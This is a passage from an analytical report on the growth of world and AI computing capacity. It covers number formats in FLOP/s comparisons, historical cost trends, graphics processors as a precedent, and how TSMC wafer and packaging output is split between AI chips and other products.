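The article then converted to 32 bits, using 756 trillion FLOP/s for each H100, and got about 400 exaFLOP/s for the new chips. It doubled the 64-bit speed of the installed base to get less than 50 exaFLOP/s, and concluded that the new chips had 8 times as much capacity. The 50 exaFLOP/s is twice the 25 for the public cloud alone, so this step left out the supercomputers. Including them lowers the ratio to about 7.

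The number format is a larger problem. In Nvidia's data sheet for the PCIe card, 756 trillion FLOP/s is the Tensor Cores' speed with sparsity in TF32, a 19-bit format. The card's ordinary 32-bit speed is 51 trillion. The article therefore rated the new chips on 19-bit matrix arithmetic that skips zeros, and the older chips on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The older cloud graphics processors were mostly A100s, which have Tensor Cores too. The article's 10 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits corresponds to about a million A100s, each with a TF32 speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity.

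| Basis of comparison | New H100s (exaFLOP/s) | Existing public cloud (exaFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary cores | 14 | 25 | 0.6 |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 28 | 50 | 0.6 |
| TF32 with sparsity for the H100s only | 416 | 50 | 8 |
| TF32 with sparsity for the H100s and A100s | 416 | 350 | 1.2 |
| TF32 without sparsity for the H100s and A100s | 208 | 190 | 1.1 |

Counted in the same number format, the new chips had 0.6 to 1.2 times the capacity of the existing cloud. The assumption of a million A100s seems reasonable, as Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 730,000 A100s and A800s, the version for China, in 2022 alone. The forecast of H100 shipments was too low, and using Epoch's figure of about 890,000 for the year raises the TF32 ratio from 1.2 to 1.9. That would nearly triple the cloud's capacity for matrix arithmetic in one year, but a ratio of 1.9 is still far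 below 8.

### Choosing a unit

The errors above suggest some working rules:

- For growth rates, keep each series in its own unit, and don't change the number format partway through. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings over three years would add a factor of 1.26 to the apparent growth in each of those years. Hilbert and López had a similar reason for rejecting SPEC, an industry benchmark for processors, since frequent new versions prevented consistent comparisons over time.
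- For levels and shares, use FLOP/s in one format for all the hardware, and state the format. Matrix units belong with matrix units and ordinary cores with ordinary cores. For AI work, 16 bits is the best single choice because nearly all AI chips have a rating for it. For most scientific simulation, 64 bits is better.
- Use ratings without sparsity, and don't set peak speeds against test results without adjusting one of them.
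- Avoid converting the inventory's total for graphics processors into FLOP/s. Counting current devices and working backwards with known hardware is less precise in appearance but depends on fewer hidden choices.
- Treat a gap of less than about tenfold between a total in MIPS and one in FLOP/s as within the error of the conversion.

In its 2023 estimate, AI Impacts added the 16-bit speeds of Google's TPUs to the 32-bit speeds of graphics processors, arguing that the TPU format, bfloat16, covers the same range of values as a 32-bit number. The operations aren't equivalent, because bfloat16 is much less precise, but TPUs made up less than 1% of the total, so the error hardly mattered. AI accelerators now supply around half or more of 16-bit capacity, so adding the two formats together today would largely determine the result.

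### Memory bandwidth and usable speed

A chip can reach its peak speed only if its memory supplies numbers fast enough. The H100 SXM can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it has to perform about 590 operations per byte read to reach its peak. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip reads each weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations per byte, which limits the chip to about 0.3% of its peak. Operators serve many users at once so that the chip uses each weight more times per read. They would need about 300 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy, even ignoring the separate data that the chip has to read for each user.

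Nvidia also sells an H100 NVL with 84% of the SXM version's 8-bit speed and 116% of its memory bandwidth. Measured by arithmetic speed, it counts as less than one H100, although it could be faster on tasks limited by memory bandwidth.

AI's share of memory bandwidth is about 17%, which is close to its share of 32-bit arithmetic and far below its share of 16-bit arithmetic. At roughly 3.35 trillion bytes per second for each H100-equivalent, the AI stock can read about 7 × 10^19 bytes per second. If the average phone in use reads 25 billion bytes per second, a PC 50 billion, a gaming card 250 billion, a console 150 billion and a server 200 billion, the device count gives about 3.2 × 10^20 for everything else. If these assumed speeds are wrong by a factor of two in either direction, AI's share is between 9% and 29%. The high 16-bit share thus comes largely from packing more matrix arithmetic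 onto each chip, and much less from moving more data.

How much of a chip's rated speed an owner can use depends on the task. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that data sheets assume a perfectly balanced workload, which real programs rarely have, and discusses other measures, including one of how quickly a computer moves data between its parts. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that a single FLOP figure has become too narrow, because designers have kept reducing the number of bits, and programs that need more bits than the hardware supports have to emulate them. A climate simulation that needs 64-bit numbers can use at most 34 trillion ordinary operations per second on an H100, or 1.7% of the chip's 8-bit rating.

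The Chip Letter excluded phones and PCs from its count because combining billions of them on one problem would be too difficult in practice and their owners may want them for other things. The device count's 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s is spread across billions of separate machines on slow connections, while a data center can use tens of thousands of accelerators on a single model. AI accelerators therefore make up a larger share of the capacity usable for such large computations than any of their shares of installed capacity indicates. Smaller supercomputers and ordinary cloud servers account for most of the rest.

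## Testing whether AI compute growth is exceptional

AI compute has grown faster than chips have improved, faster than all general-purpose computing, and faster than graphics processors did when they were new. Its lead over graphics processors, the closest precedent, is modest, and the old figures behind that comparison are doubtful. These comparisons use growth rates, which hardly depend on the number format, unlike shares of capacity. Growth rates can also be used to estimate how much AI has raised the growth of the world total.

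### Moore's law and the cost of computing

The AI compute stock has grown by a factor of two to three a year, while Moore's law gives 1.41. This gap is weak evidence that AI growth is exceptional, because the total capacity of a growing stock of computers can easily grow faster than the speed of its chips. If each year's chips are 1.41 times as fast as the last and factories ship 10% more of them, the capacity added each year grows by a factor of 1.55, and the stock eventually grows at the same rate. World general-purpose capacity outgrew Moore's law for two decades with only 8% more devices a year. A stock grows more slowly than Moore's law only if sales shrink or new machines improve more slowly than transistor counts.

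A more informative question is whether AI chips improve unusually fast for their price. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of the cost of computing. It estimates how many standard computations per second 253 devices could do, and at what cost, from mechanical calculators to the PCs of 2006. No single test suits all these machines, so Nordhaus chained several together: addition speed for the early calculators, a formula calibrated on real programs for computers up to about 1975, and benchmark programs after that. To check the chained index for drift, a colleague had a PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the PC was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper, compared with 4.1 × 10^11 in the chained index.

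Nordhaus found that performance per constant dollar improved by an average of 45% a year after 1945. This is a logarithmic rate, so the annual growth factor is *e* to the power 0.45, or 1.57. Treating it as an ordinary percentage would understate the total improvement from 1945 to 2006 more than a hundredfold. The table converts his rates to growth factors.

| Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Growth factor in computing per dollar |
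|---|---|---|
| 1945–2006 | 45% | 1.57 |
| 1945–1980 | 37% | 1.45 |
| 1970s | 22% | 1.25 |
| 1980–2006 | 64% | 1.90 |

The 87% a year that Nordhaus gives for the world's fastest supercomputer from 1993 to 2006 is an exception in the article because it is an ordinary growth rate, equal to about 63% in logarithmic terms. Smaller computers improved at a similar logarithmic rate, about 64% a year, from 1982 to 2001, although he describes the supercomputer rate as higher.

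AI chips have improved no faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on them has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance here is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits per operation, so a switch to shorter formats doesn't count as progress. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also an average gain of 49% a year over nine years.

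That is a little below Nordhaus's average since 1945 and well below his rate after 1980. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Nordhaus counted whole computers and their running costs, while Epoch AI counts only the chips. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their suppliers, which makes them look cheaper than they would be on the open market. Even so, nothing in the price record suggests that AI chips are departing from the historical trend in computing.

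The rest of the growth comes from spending. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives the following split.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billion 2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The last column differs somewhat from the growth in additions calculated earlier because that calculation uses another version of the sales data and a slightly different set of chips. Over the two years, spending rose fivefold and performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold, so spending accounts for about two thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In 2025, however, the improvement in performance per dollar contributed more than the increase in spending.

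### A trend that may itself accelerate

Comparing AI with a constant historical rate assumes that there was one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on six series: storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting technologies and fitted the curve

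*y*(*t*) = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ)

where *y* is performance, *t* is the year, and α, β and λ are numbers estimated from the data. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. With λ at −0.1, for example, a technology that doubles every two years now would double about 25 days sooner with each passing year, and the doubling time would reach zero after 29 years. No real technology can do that, so such a curve has to break down at some point.

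Nagy and colleagues found λ below zero, with statistical significance, in all six series, so they could reject constant exponential growth. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted slightly better than the curve in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to establish which model was right. Nordhaus had interpreted the same kind of record as showing a single break around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues declined to treat their break dates as technological revolutions, and they quote a warning that one can tell almost any story by choosing where the segments begin. That warning also applies to AI growth rates measured from 2022, just before the surge in H100 sales.

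Growth can accelerate in this way even if no single technology starts improving faster. When several technologies each improve at a constant rate, those that improve fastest take over the record in time, so the record grows faster and faster. AI accelerators could be the latest to take the lead, in which case growth above the long-run average would be normal.

However, the series end before the large-scale sale of AI chips, and Nagy and colleagues caution that their curves may not predict anything. Improvement in ordinary processors slowed in the 2000s. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) reports, from official US price data, that chip performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by less than 10% a year after 2008. AI chips, at 49% a year, are improving at roughly the pace of ordinary processors in the early 2000s.

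The slowdown is probably smaller than those data suggest. Nordhaus found that the official price index for computers fell by 23% a year from 1969 to 2004, relative to other prices, while his own index of the price of computing fell by 50% to 58%. One reason for the gap is that statisticians tracked the prices of components and features instead of measuring how fast the machines ran. The peak speed of game consoles at a broadly similar price rose 28% a year from 2013 to 2020, which also suggests a milder slowdown.

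### All general-purpose computing

General-purpose computing capacity grew by a factor of 1.61 a year from 1986 to 2007, and by 1.82 a year in its fastest seven-year period, 1993 to 2000. Epoch AI puts the growth factor for Nvidia's AI chips at 2.3 a year since 2019. The factor of 3.3 a year for all major designers since 2022 reflects sales more than the stock. At 2.3 a year, the AI stock doubles 1.4 times as often as general-purpose capacity did in its fastest period, and at 3.3 it doubles twice as often.

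Short periods produce more extreme average growth rates, so comparing periods of equal length is fairer. Nvidia's AI chips had a combined speed of about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s in early 2019. At the end of 2025, they made up about two thirds of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. If the 2019 figure also counts 16-bit operations, Nvidia's stock grew 500-fold in just under seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. General-purpose computing capacity grew 66-fold in the seven years from 1993 to 2000.

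The baseline of 1.6 also has some independent support. Nordhaus estimated that US computing power per hour worked rose from about one unit in the middle of the twentieth century to about 10^12 units in 2005, where one unit is the speed of a person calculating by hand. That is growth by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, depending on whether "the middle" means 1945 or 1955. His figures are rough, but he made them from different data and for a different purpose.

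Adding graphics processors and other application-specific chips raises the historical rate considerably. The two groups together grew by 63% a year from 1986 to 1993, 87% from 1993 to 2000 and 95% from 2000 to 2007. The last rate, a factor of 1.95 a year for seven years, is much closer to the AI rates than the usual 1.6 is. These figures depend heavily on how Hilbert and López converted graphics speeds into instructions. If the conversion overstated the speed of graphics processors tenfold, the rate for 2000 to 2007 falls to between 63% and 83%, depending on how much of the 2000 total came from graphics.

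The main weakness of this test is that it compares one part of computing, AI accelerators, with the historical total for general-purpose computing. Some parts of any total grow faster than the total, and AI chips attract attention because they grew fast. The same test in 2007 could have made consoles and phones look exceptional, since they were also outgrowing the total. A better test would compare AI chips with an earlier category of hardware that was also new at the time.

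### Graphics processors as a precedent

The computing capacity of graphics processors, from which AI accelerators developed, grew by a factor of at least 2.07 a year between 1986 and 2007. In 1986 microcontrollers supplied 90% of the capacity in the application-specific sample, so graphics processors supplied at most the other 10%, or 4.3 × 10^7 MIPS. In 2007 graphics processors supplied 97% of the capacity in a much larger sample, or about 1.8 × 10^14 MIPS, at least 4 million times as much as in 1986.

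| Stock | Period | Growth factor per year | Total multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 1986–2007 | at least 2.07 | at least 4 million |
| Graphics processors | 2000–2007 | 2.0–2.1 | 120–200 |
| Nvidia's AI chips | early 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 500 |
| AI chips of all major designers | 2022–2025 | 2.3–2.8 | 30–58 |

The range in the last row comes from uncertainty about the number of AI chips before 2022, which the earlier estimates put at 350,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. AI has grown faster than graphics processors did, but by a far smaller margin than the comparison with general-purpose computing suggests. AI's growth record is also much shorter. For the AI stock to multiply from its level at the start of 2022 by as much as graphics processors did over their whole record, it would have to pass 1.5 trillion H100-equivalents, nearly 200 per person.

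Over seven years, however, AI compute is almost certain to grow at least as fast as graphics processors did on average. At the published rates, cumulative sales come to about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, including about 8 million in the latest quarter. If quarterly sales stayed at that level and owners retired nothing, the stock would still reach about 110 million by the end of 2028. It would then have grown by a factor of 2.07 to 2.28 a year since the start of 2022, which is at or above the graphics processors' average.

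The 2.07 is only as reliable as the old figures, which could be too high or too low. The 10% share for 1986 is an upper limit. If graphics processors made up 1% of the sample that year, they grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, and most of AI's lead disappears.

The 2007 figure may be too high. If Hilbert and López counted one floating-point operation as one instruction, their total equals the capacity of about 520 million GeForce 8800 GTX gaming cards. The world had around a billion PCs then, most with far weaker graphics. An error in the conversion affects the growth rate only if it changed over time, which is possible because early graphics chips worked differently from those of 2007. If the 2007 figure alone is ten times too high, the growth factor falls to 1.85. If it is 64 times too high, which is the gap between the highest and lowest defensible ratings for the 8800 GTX, the factor falls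 to 1.7. Nordhaus (2002) had objected to instruction counts for a related reason in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft of his article. He compared rating a computer in MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute, since the count ignores how much work each instruction does.

World computing capacity has therefore plausibly grown by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.3 a year historically. The AI compute stock's growth factor of 2.3 to 2.8 a year is at the top of that range or above it.

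Another test is how fast a new class of chips displaces the old ones, measured by growth in the ratio of the new chips' capacity to the capacity of everything else. A constant conversion factor cancels out here too. For graphics processors, this ratio grew at least 245-fold from 1986 to 2007, or by a factor of about 1.3 a year. For AI accelerators at 16 bits, it grew about 12-fold in the three years to the end of 2025, or by a factor of 2.3 a year.

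AI has thus overtaken other computing much more quickly, both because it grew faster and because the growth of other computing slowed. The capacity of everything other than graphics processors grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year before 2007, while non-AI capacity now grows by a factor of roughly 1.3. This slowdown explains about 40% of the difference on a logarithmic scale. That share is approximate because the non-AI growth rate is an assumption.

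### The effect on the world total

Fast growth in a tiny class of chips barely changes the world total, so the effect of AI depends on its share as well as its growth. Let *s* be AI's share of world capacity at the start of a year, *a* the growth rate of AI capacity and *o* the growth rate of all other capacity. AI capacity then grows from *s* to *s*(1 + *a*) and the rest from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)(1 + *o*). Adding these up and subtracting the original total gives

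growth of the total = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *o*

Suppose AI capacity triples in a year, which is growth of 200%, and other capacity grows by 25%.

| AI's share at the start of the year | Contribution of AI (percentage points) | Contribution of other computing (percentage points) | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 22.5 | 42.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5% |

AI's contribution to total growth is proportional to its share of world computing capacity. Suppose AI compute triples each year, which is 200% growth, and the rest grows 25%. The total then grows at 61%, the historical rate for general-purpose computing, when AI's share is (61 − 25) / (200 − 25), or about 21%. Below that share, the total grows more slowly than it did before 2007.

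The total's growth rate also rises when the growth rates of both parts are constant. If AI starts with a 10% share, its share rises to 21% after one year, 39% after two and 61% after three. The total grows by 42.5% in the first year, then by 62%, 93% and 131% over the next three years. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that computing had entered a new phase, even though each part was still on its old trend. In the long run, the total's growth rate approaches AI's, and it falls only when AI's growth slows.

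In the 2025 estimates, the answer again depends on the number format. At 16 bits, AI made up 40–58% of world capacity at the start of the year, and its stock grew about 2.7-fold. World capacity therefore grew by 87–112%, compared with about 28% for non-AI devices alone. At 32 bits, AI's share was much smaller, and world capacity grew by at most 35–40%.

The 32-bit figure is well below the historical 61%, so by that measure AI has only partly made up for the slowdown in other computing. The 16-bit figure is above the 82% that general-purpose computing averaged in its fastest seven years, and close to the 95% for the inventory's combined total from 2000 to 2007. If that 95% is inflated, world computing probably grew faster in 2025 than its average rate in any seven-year period in the inventory. It may not have grown faster than in the best single year, since general-purpose capacity grew by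 at least 88% in 1998.

The formula takes the growth of other computing as given. If AI chips used up memory or factory space, other computing grew more slowly than it would have without them. Suppose other computing grew by 25% but would have grown by 35% without AI chips. With AI at a 10% share, the loss is 0.9 × 10, or 9 percentage points of world growth, which cancels almost half of AI's contribution of 20 points. Displacement matters less as AI's share grows. At a 50% share, the loss is 5 points against a contribution of 100.

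Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to the economy. Faster computing raises economic welfare roughly in proportion to computers' share of all capital. That share rose from 0.1% in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, so the rapid progress of the early decades had little effect on the wider economy at the time.

### Arguments that the growth is exceptional

Growth rates alone are weak evidence that AI compute growth is exceptional, since graphics processors may have grown almost as fast. A better argument is that AI reached those rates at a larger scale. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, by the calculation above. Market reports put the global computer hardware industry's 2009 revenue at $193 billion to $320 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Spending on graphics processors never reached the scale of 2025 AI chip spending during the years the inventory covers.

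Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was almost 40% of all growth, and more than information technology investment contributed at the height of the dot-com boom.

Power capacity has grown along with spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, because performance grew 2.5 times a year while performance per watt improved only 1.34 times. The paper projects that the leading system of June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial facility. It would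 perform 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second, as many as all the AI accelerators in the world at the end of 2025.

The growth of AI compute differs from the earlier growth of world computing capacity in how much it has relied on additional silicon, electricity and money. Before 2007, world capacity grew mostly through better devices.

But the same observation is a reason to doubt that the growth will last. Chip improvement can continue for decades, while spending can't rise fivefold every two years for long before it reaches the limits of what companies can borrow or earn. Additions have already been growing more slowly since 2024. Growth in general-purpose capacity also slowed after the dot-com boom, from 82% a year before 2000 to 56% a year afterward. The inventory doesn't show that the end of the boom caused the slowdown, but it does show that very fast growth can end without the underlying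 technology failing.

Some expansion is already under way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) projects that Meta's Hyperion site will hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026. It estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit to much of 2028's capacity in advance. These commitments make a sudden stop less likely, although a company can still delay or cancel the chips that would fill a building.

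### Arguments that the growth continues an old pattern

New classes of device have repeatedly overtaken older ones in total computing capacity, as PCs overtook pocket calculators and graphics processors overtook microcontrollers. One view is that AI accelerators are the next such class, and that we should expect rapid growth from a new product with many uses.

The argument is sound but limited, because a new class of device doesn't have to grow at 2.5 times a year. The consoles, phones and other devices that joined PCs after 2000 grew at only 1.77 times a year as a group. Graphics processors are the only class in the inventory that clearly grew at a rate close to AI's, and one case with uncertain figures is weak evidence of a pattern.

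Thompson and Spanuth give a more specific reason to expect the change. They argue that computing was already moving from universal processors, which can run any program reasonably well, to specialized ones that do fewer things much faster. Universal processors had won earlier because they kept improving, so a company that paid for a specialized chip gained a one-time jump in speed that universal processors soon matched.

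Their figures for chip improvement show how much that calculation changed. Suppose a specialized chip is ten times as fast as a universal one for the same money. If universal chips improve by 48% a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, they catch up in about six years. If they improve by 10% a year, they need 24 years. Even if the true rate after 2008 was closer to 28%, they need more than nine years. The specialized chip then keeps its advantage for much longer, so many more projects justify the cost of designing one.

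Thompson and Spanuth expected the move away from universal chips to reinforce itself, because sales of those chips finance their improvement and each customer who leaves makes the next generation harder to fund. Costs were also rising. A factory cost about $7 billion, and only three of the 25 companies that made cutting-edge chips at the start of the century were still investing enough to keep up. Thompson and Spanuth predicted a "fast lane" of applications with powerful dedicated chips and a "slow lane" that depends on ordinary processors. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, they named deep learning, the neural-network training behind today's AI systems, as a leading example.

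The record since then fits that prediction rather well, as the AI stock has grown far faster than the capacity of other devices. The theory explains why AI developers buy accelerators instead of ordinary servers, but not why they spent five times as much on them in 2025 as in 2023, which depends on demand for AI. With constant budgets, a shift to specialized chips would have produced a jump in capacity followed by growth at the pace of chip improvement, around 50% a year.

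Comparing company and public-sector systems helps to separate the effect of better hardware from that of bigger budgets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of the leading AI systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year for companies and 1.9 for the public sector. Governments and universities could buy similar chips, but they had smaller and steadier budgets. Their growth of 90% a year is close to the 80% that the TOP500 total averaged from 1993 to 2014 and to the inventory's combined rate of 95% from 2000 to 2007. Companies' share of the AI computing power in the dataset rose from 40% to 80% over the same six years, so their faster growth now largely determines growth in the total. The evidence is not conclusive, because public and private systems also differ in purpose and the dataset is far from complete. It suggests that new hardware bought on ordinary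 budgets would have kept AI compute growth close to the fastest in the historical record, and that commercial spending pushed it higher.

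## Chips and memory: new production or production taken from other products

Factories can supply more AI chips by raising their total output or by making fewer chips for other products. They make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 30 centimeters across, so wafers are a convenient unit for telling the two apart:

reallocated share = non-AI wafers forgone / added AI wafers

The number of wafers taken from other products is the number of non-AI wafers that factories would have made without the growth of AI, minus the number of non-AI wafers they actually made. The rest of the added AI wafers come from new capacity.

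The share of added AI output that was taken from other products depends on what we assume the factory would have made without AI. Suppose a factory's monthly output rises from 100 to 120 wafers, with AI output rising from 5 to 30 and output for other products falling from 95 to 90. If other output would have stayed at 95 without AI, then 5 of the 25 added AI wafers, or 20%, were taken from other products. If other output would have grown to 105, then 15 of the 25, or 60%, were taken from other products.

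The higher figure also depends on why the factory expanded. Other products could have reached 105 wafers only if capacity had grown to at least 110 without the extra AI orders. If the owner expanded only because AI customers committed to buying the output, capacity would otherwise have stayed at 100. Other products could then have had at most 95 wafers, and the reallocated share would be at most 20%.

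### World silicon output

World wafer shipments show little about how much production has moved from other products to AI chips. SEMI (2026), a chip industry trade association, reports that manufacturers shipped 12,973 million square inches of blank silicon wafers in 2025, 5.8% more than in 2024. SEMI's quarterly figures for the first nine months of 2026 add up to 11% more than in the same months of 2025. Shipments rose 25% between the third quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, from 3,010 million square inches (SEMI, 2024) to 3,756 million, while the AI stock grew at least fifteenfold.

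AI chips use too little silicon to stand out in these totals. The processors of the four largest AI chip designers took roughly 383,000 wafers in 2025, by the estimate below. At about 110 square inches per wafer, that is 0.3% of the world's silicon area. Their memory takes perhaps 2%, assuming a wafer of this specialized memory holds about 1,000 gigabytes. AI could have displaced much of the most advanced production without visibly changing the total.

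The totals suggest that AI chips were unlikely to have taken production from the older chip generations used in cars, factory equipment and consumer electronics. SEMI describes strong demand for advanced wafers in 2025 but a slow recovery in these older generations, whose buyers were still working through excess stocks. A factory with idle lines doesn't have to turn away a carmaker to serve an AI customer, and factories that make older chips usually can't make AI processors anyway.

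### Advanced processors through 2025

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI processors, under contract to the companies that design them. It names its manufacturing generations in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, and the AI chips of 2025 came from its 5 nm and 3 nm generations. TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers from these generations went to AI, so Epoch AI estimates the number. It calculates total production by dividing TSMC's revenue from each generation by an assumed price per wafer and adding about 10% for other manufacturers. It then compares that total with the silicon needed for the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its quarterly figures add up to the following.

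| Year | All 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | AI share | AI wafers | Other wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,495,000 | 7.1% | 177,000 | 2,318,000 |
| 2025 | 3,829,000 | about 10% | 383,000 | 3,446,000 |
| Growth | 53% | | 116% | 49% |

The number of wafers used for AI more than doubled, but other products still received over five times as many of the additional wafers as AI did. If the output of other products would have stayed at its 2024 level without AI, then AI did not reduce it.

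However, other products make up so much of the total that a small change in their assumed output without AI reverses the answer. AI added 206,000 wafers. The reallocated share would be 20% if other output would have been 1.2% higher without AI, and 100% if it would have been 6% higher. The wafer counts aren't accurate enough to detect such differences. For example, SemiAnalysis's total for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 is 7% below Epoch AI's. The column for other wafers also includes AI chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

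Epoch AI's earlier *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that AI used about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025 instead of 10%, mostly because it assumes that processors leave the factory 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, rather than 10. It therefore divides by the smaller output of an earlier period, 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Twelve percent of that is 384,000 to 420,000 wafers, so the two estimates nearly agree on how many wafers AI used.

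The counts don't show whether AI chips displaced other products, so evidence of scarcity is more useful. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2024 and 2025, and notes that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly called packaging sold out while advanced processor production remained more flexible. If TSMC could still find wafers for customers who wanted them, AI chips took few wafers from other products. It seems reasonable to estimate that 0–20% of AI processor production in this period was reallocated from other products.

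### Packaging

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory on a shared base. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, is used in nearly all high-end AI accelerators. According to analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI, its monthly capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 expected by the end of 2026.

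Almost all of this growth in CoWoS capacity is new production, because there was very little to take from other products. Even if other products had used all of the 2023 capacity and AI chips had then taken it over completely, that would account for only about 17% of the increase to the end of 2026. AI chips were already the main use. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, and 83–86% in the following quarters, after TSMC had expanded it.

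### The shortage of 3 nm wafers in 2026

Advanced processors became scarcer in 2026. TSMC reports revenue by use, and its high-performance computing category includes AI accelerators and processors for servers and PCs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* gives each category's share of revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives the shares for the same quarter of 2026. The amounts below are those shares multiplied by total revenue.

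| Use | Q3 2025 (billion dollars) | Q3 2026 (billion dollars) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 18.9 (57%) | 31.8 (68%) | +68% |
| Smartphones | 9.9 (30%) | 9.8 (21%) | −1% |
| Everything else | 4.3 (13%) | 5.1 (11%) | +19% |
| Total | 33.1 | 46.7 | +41% |

Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell by nearly a third while revenue from phones stayed flat, so the falling share doesn't prove that AI pushed phones out. SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC* describes a longer shift in which phones fell from 46% to 29% of TSMC's revenue. Revenue from phones still rose over that period if total revenue grew by more than 59%, and the total grew by 41% in the single year to the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025).

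Flat phone revenue after years of growth suggests that some phone chip sales were lost. If phone revenue would otherwise have grown by 10%, the loss was $1.1 billion, equal to 9% of the increase in high-performance computing revenue. If it would have grown by 20%, the loss was 16% of that increase. The loss in wafers was probably larger, because the average price of a wafer rose. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC shipped about 10% more wafers than in the previous quarter, while revenue grew by 16%, so revenue per wafer rose by about 6% in three months. Part of that rise came from higher prices and part from a shift towards newer generations. If phone customers paid 10% more per wafer than a year earlier, flat revenue would mean 9% fewer wafers.

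The pressure was greatest at 3 nm, because several new AI chips moved there from 5 nm. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI-related wafers make up just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will reach 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. If AI had 10% of 3 nm output in 2025, the same as its share of the 3 nm and 5 nm generations together, the 2026 estimate implies that its share rose nearly sixfold in a year.

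| Total 3 nm output in 2026 | AI (58%) | Other | Added AI wafers | Lost by others | Reallocated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 87 | 63 | 77 | 27 | 35% |
| 200 | 116 | 84 | 106 | 6 | 6% |

TSMC's 3 nm revenue roughly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Part of the increase came from higher prices, so output probably grew by less, which puts the share between the table's two rows. The table assumes that other products would have stayed at 90. If they would otherwise have grown by 10%, the shares rise to 47% and 14%.

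However, some customers left 3 nm voluntarily. The 2 nm generation rose from 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), to 8% in the third. A phone processor that moves to 2 nm drops out of the 3 nm count even though it is still being made. Allowing for this, a range of 5–45% seems right for processors in 2026.

Market analysts broadly confirm the shortage. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) attributes a shortage of the most advanced capacity to the shift towards AI, and Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* gives a ballpark estimate of demand at 110–120% of available capacity. Other customers can still grow during a shortage. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projected that Apple, the largest phone customer, would spend 20% more at TSMC in 2026, compared with 47% more for Nvidia.

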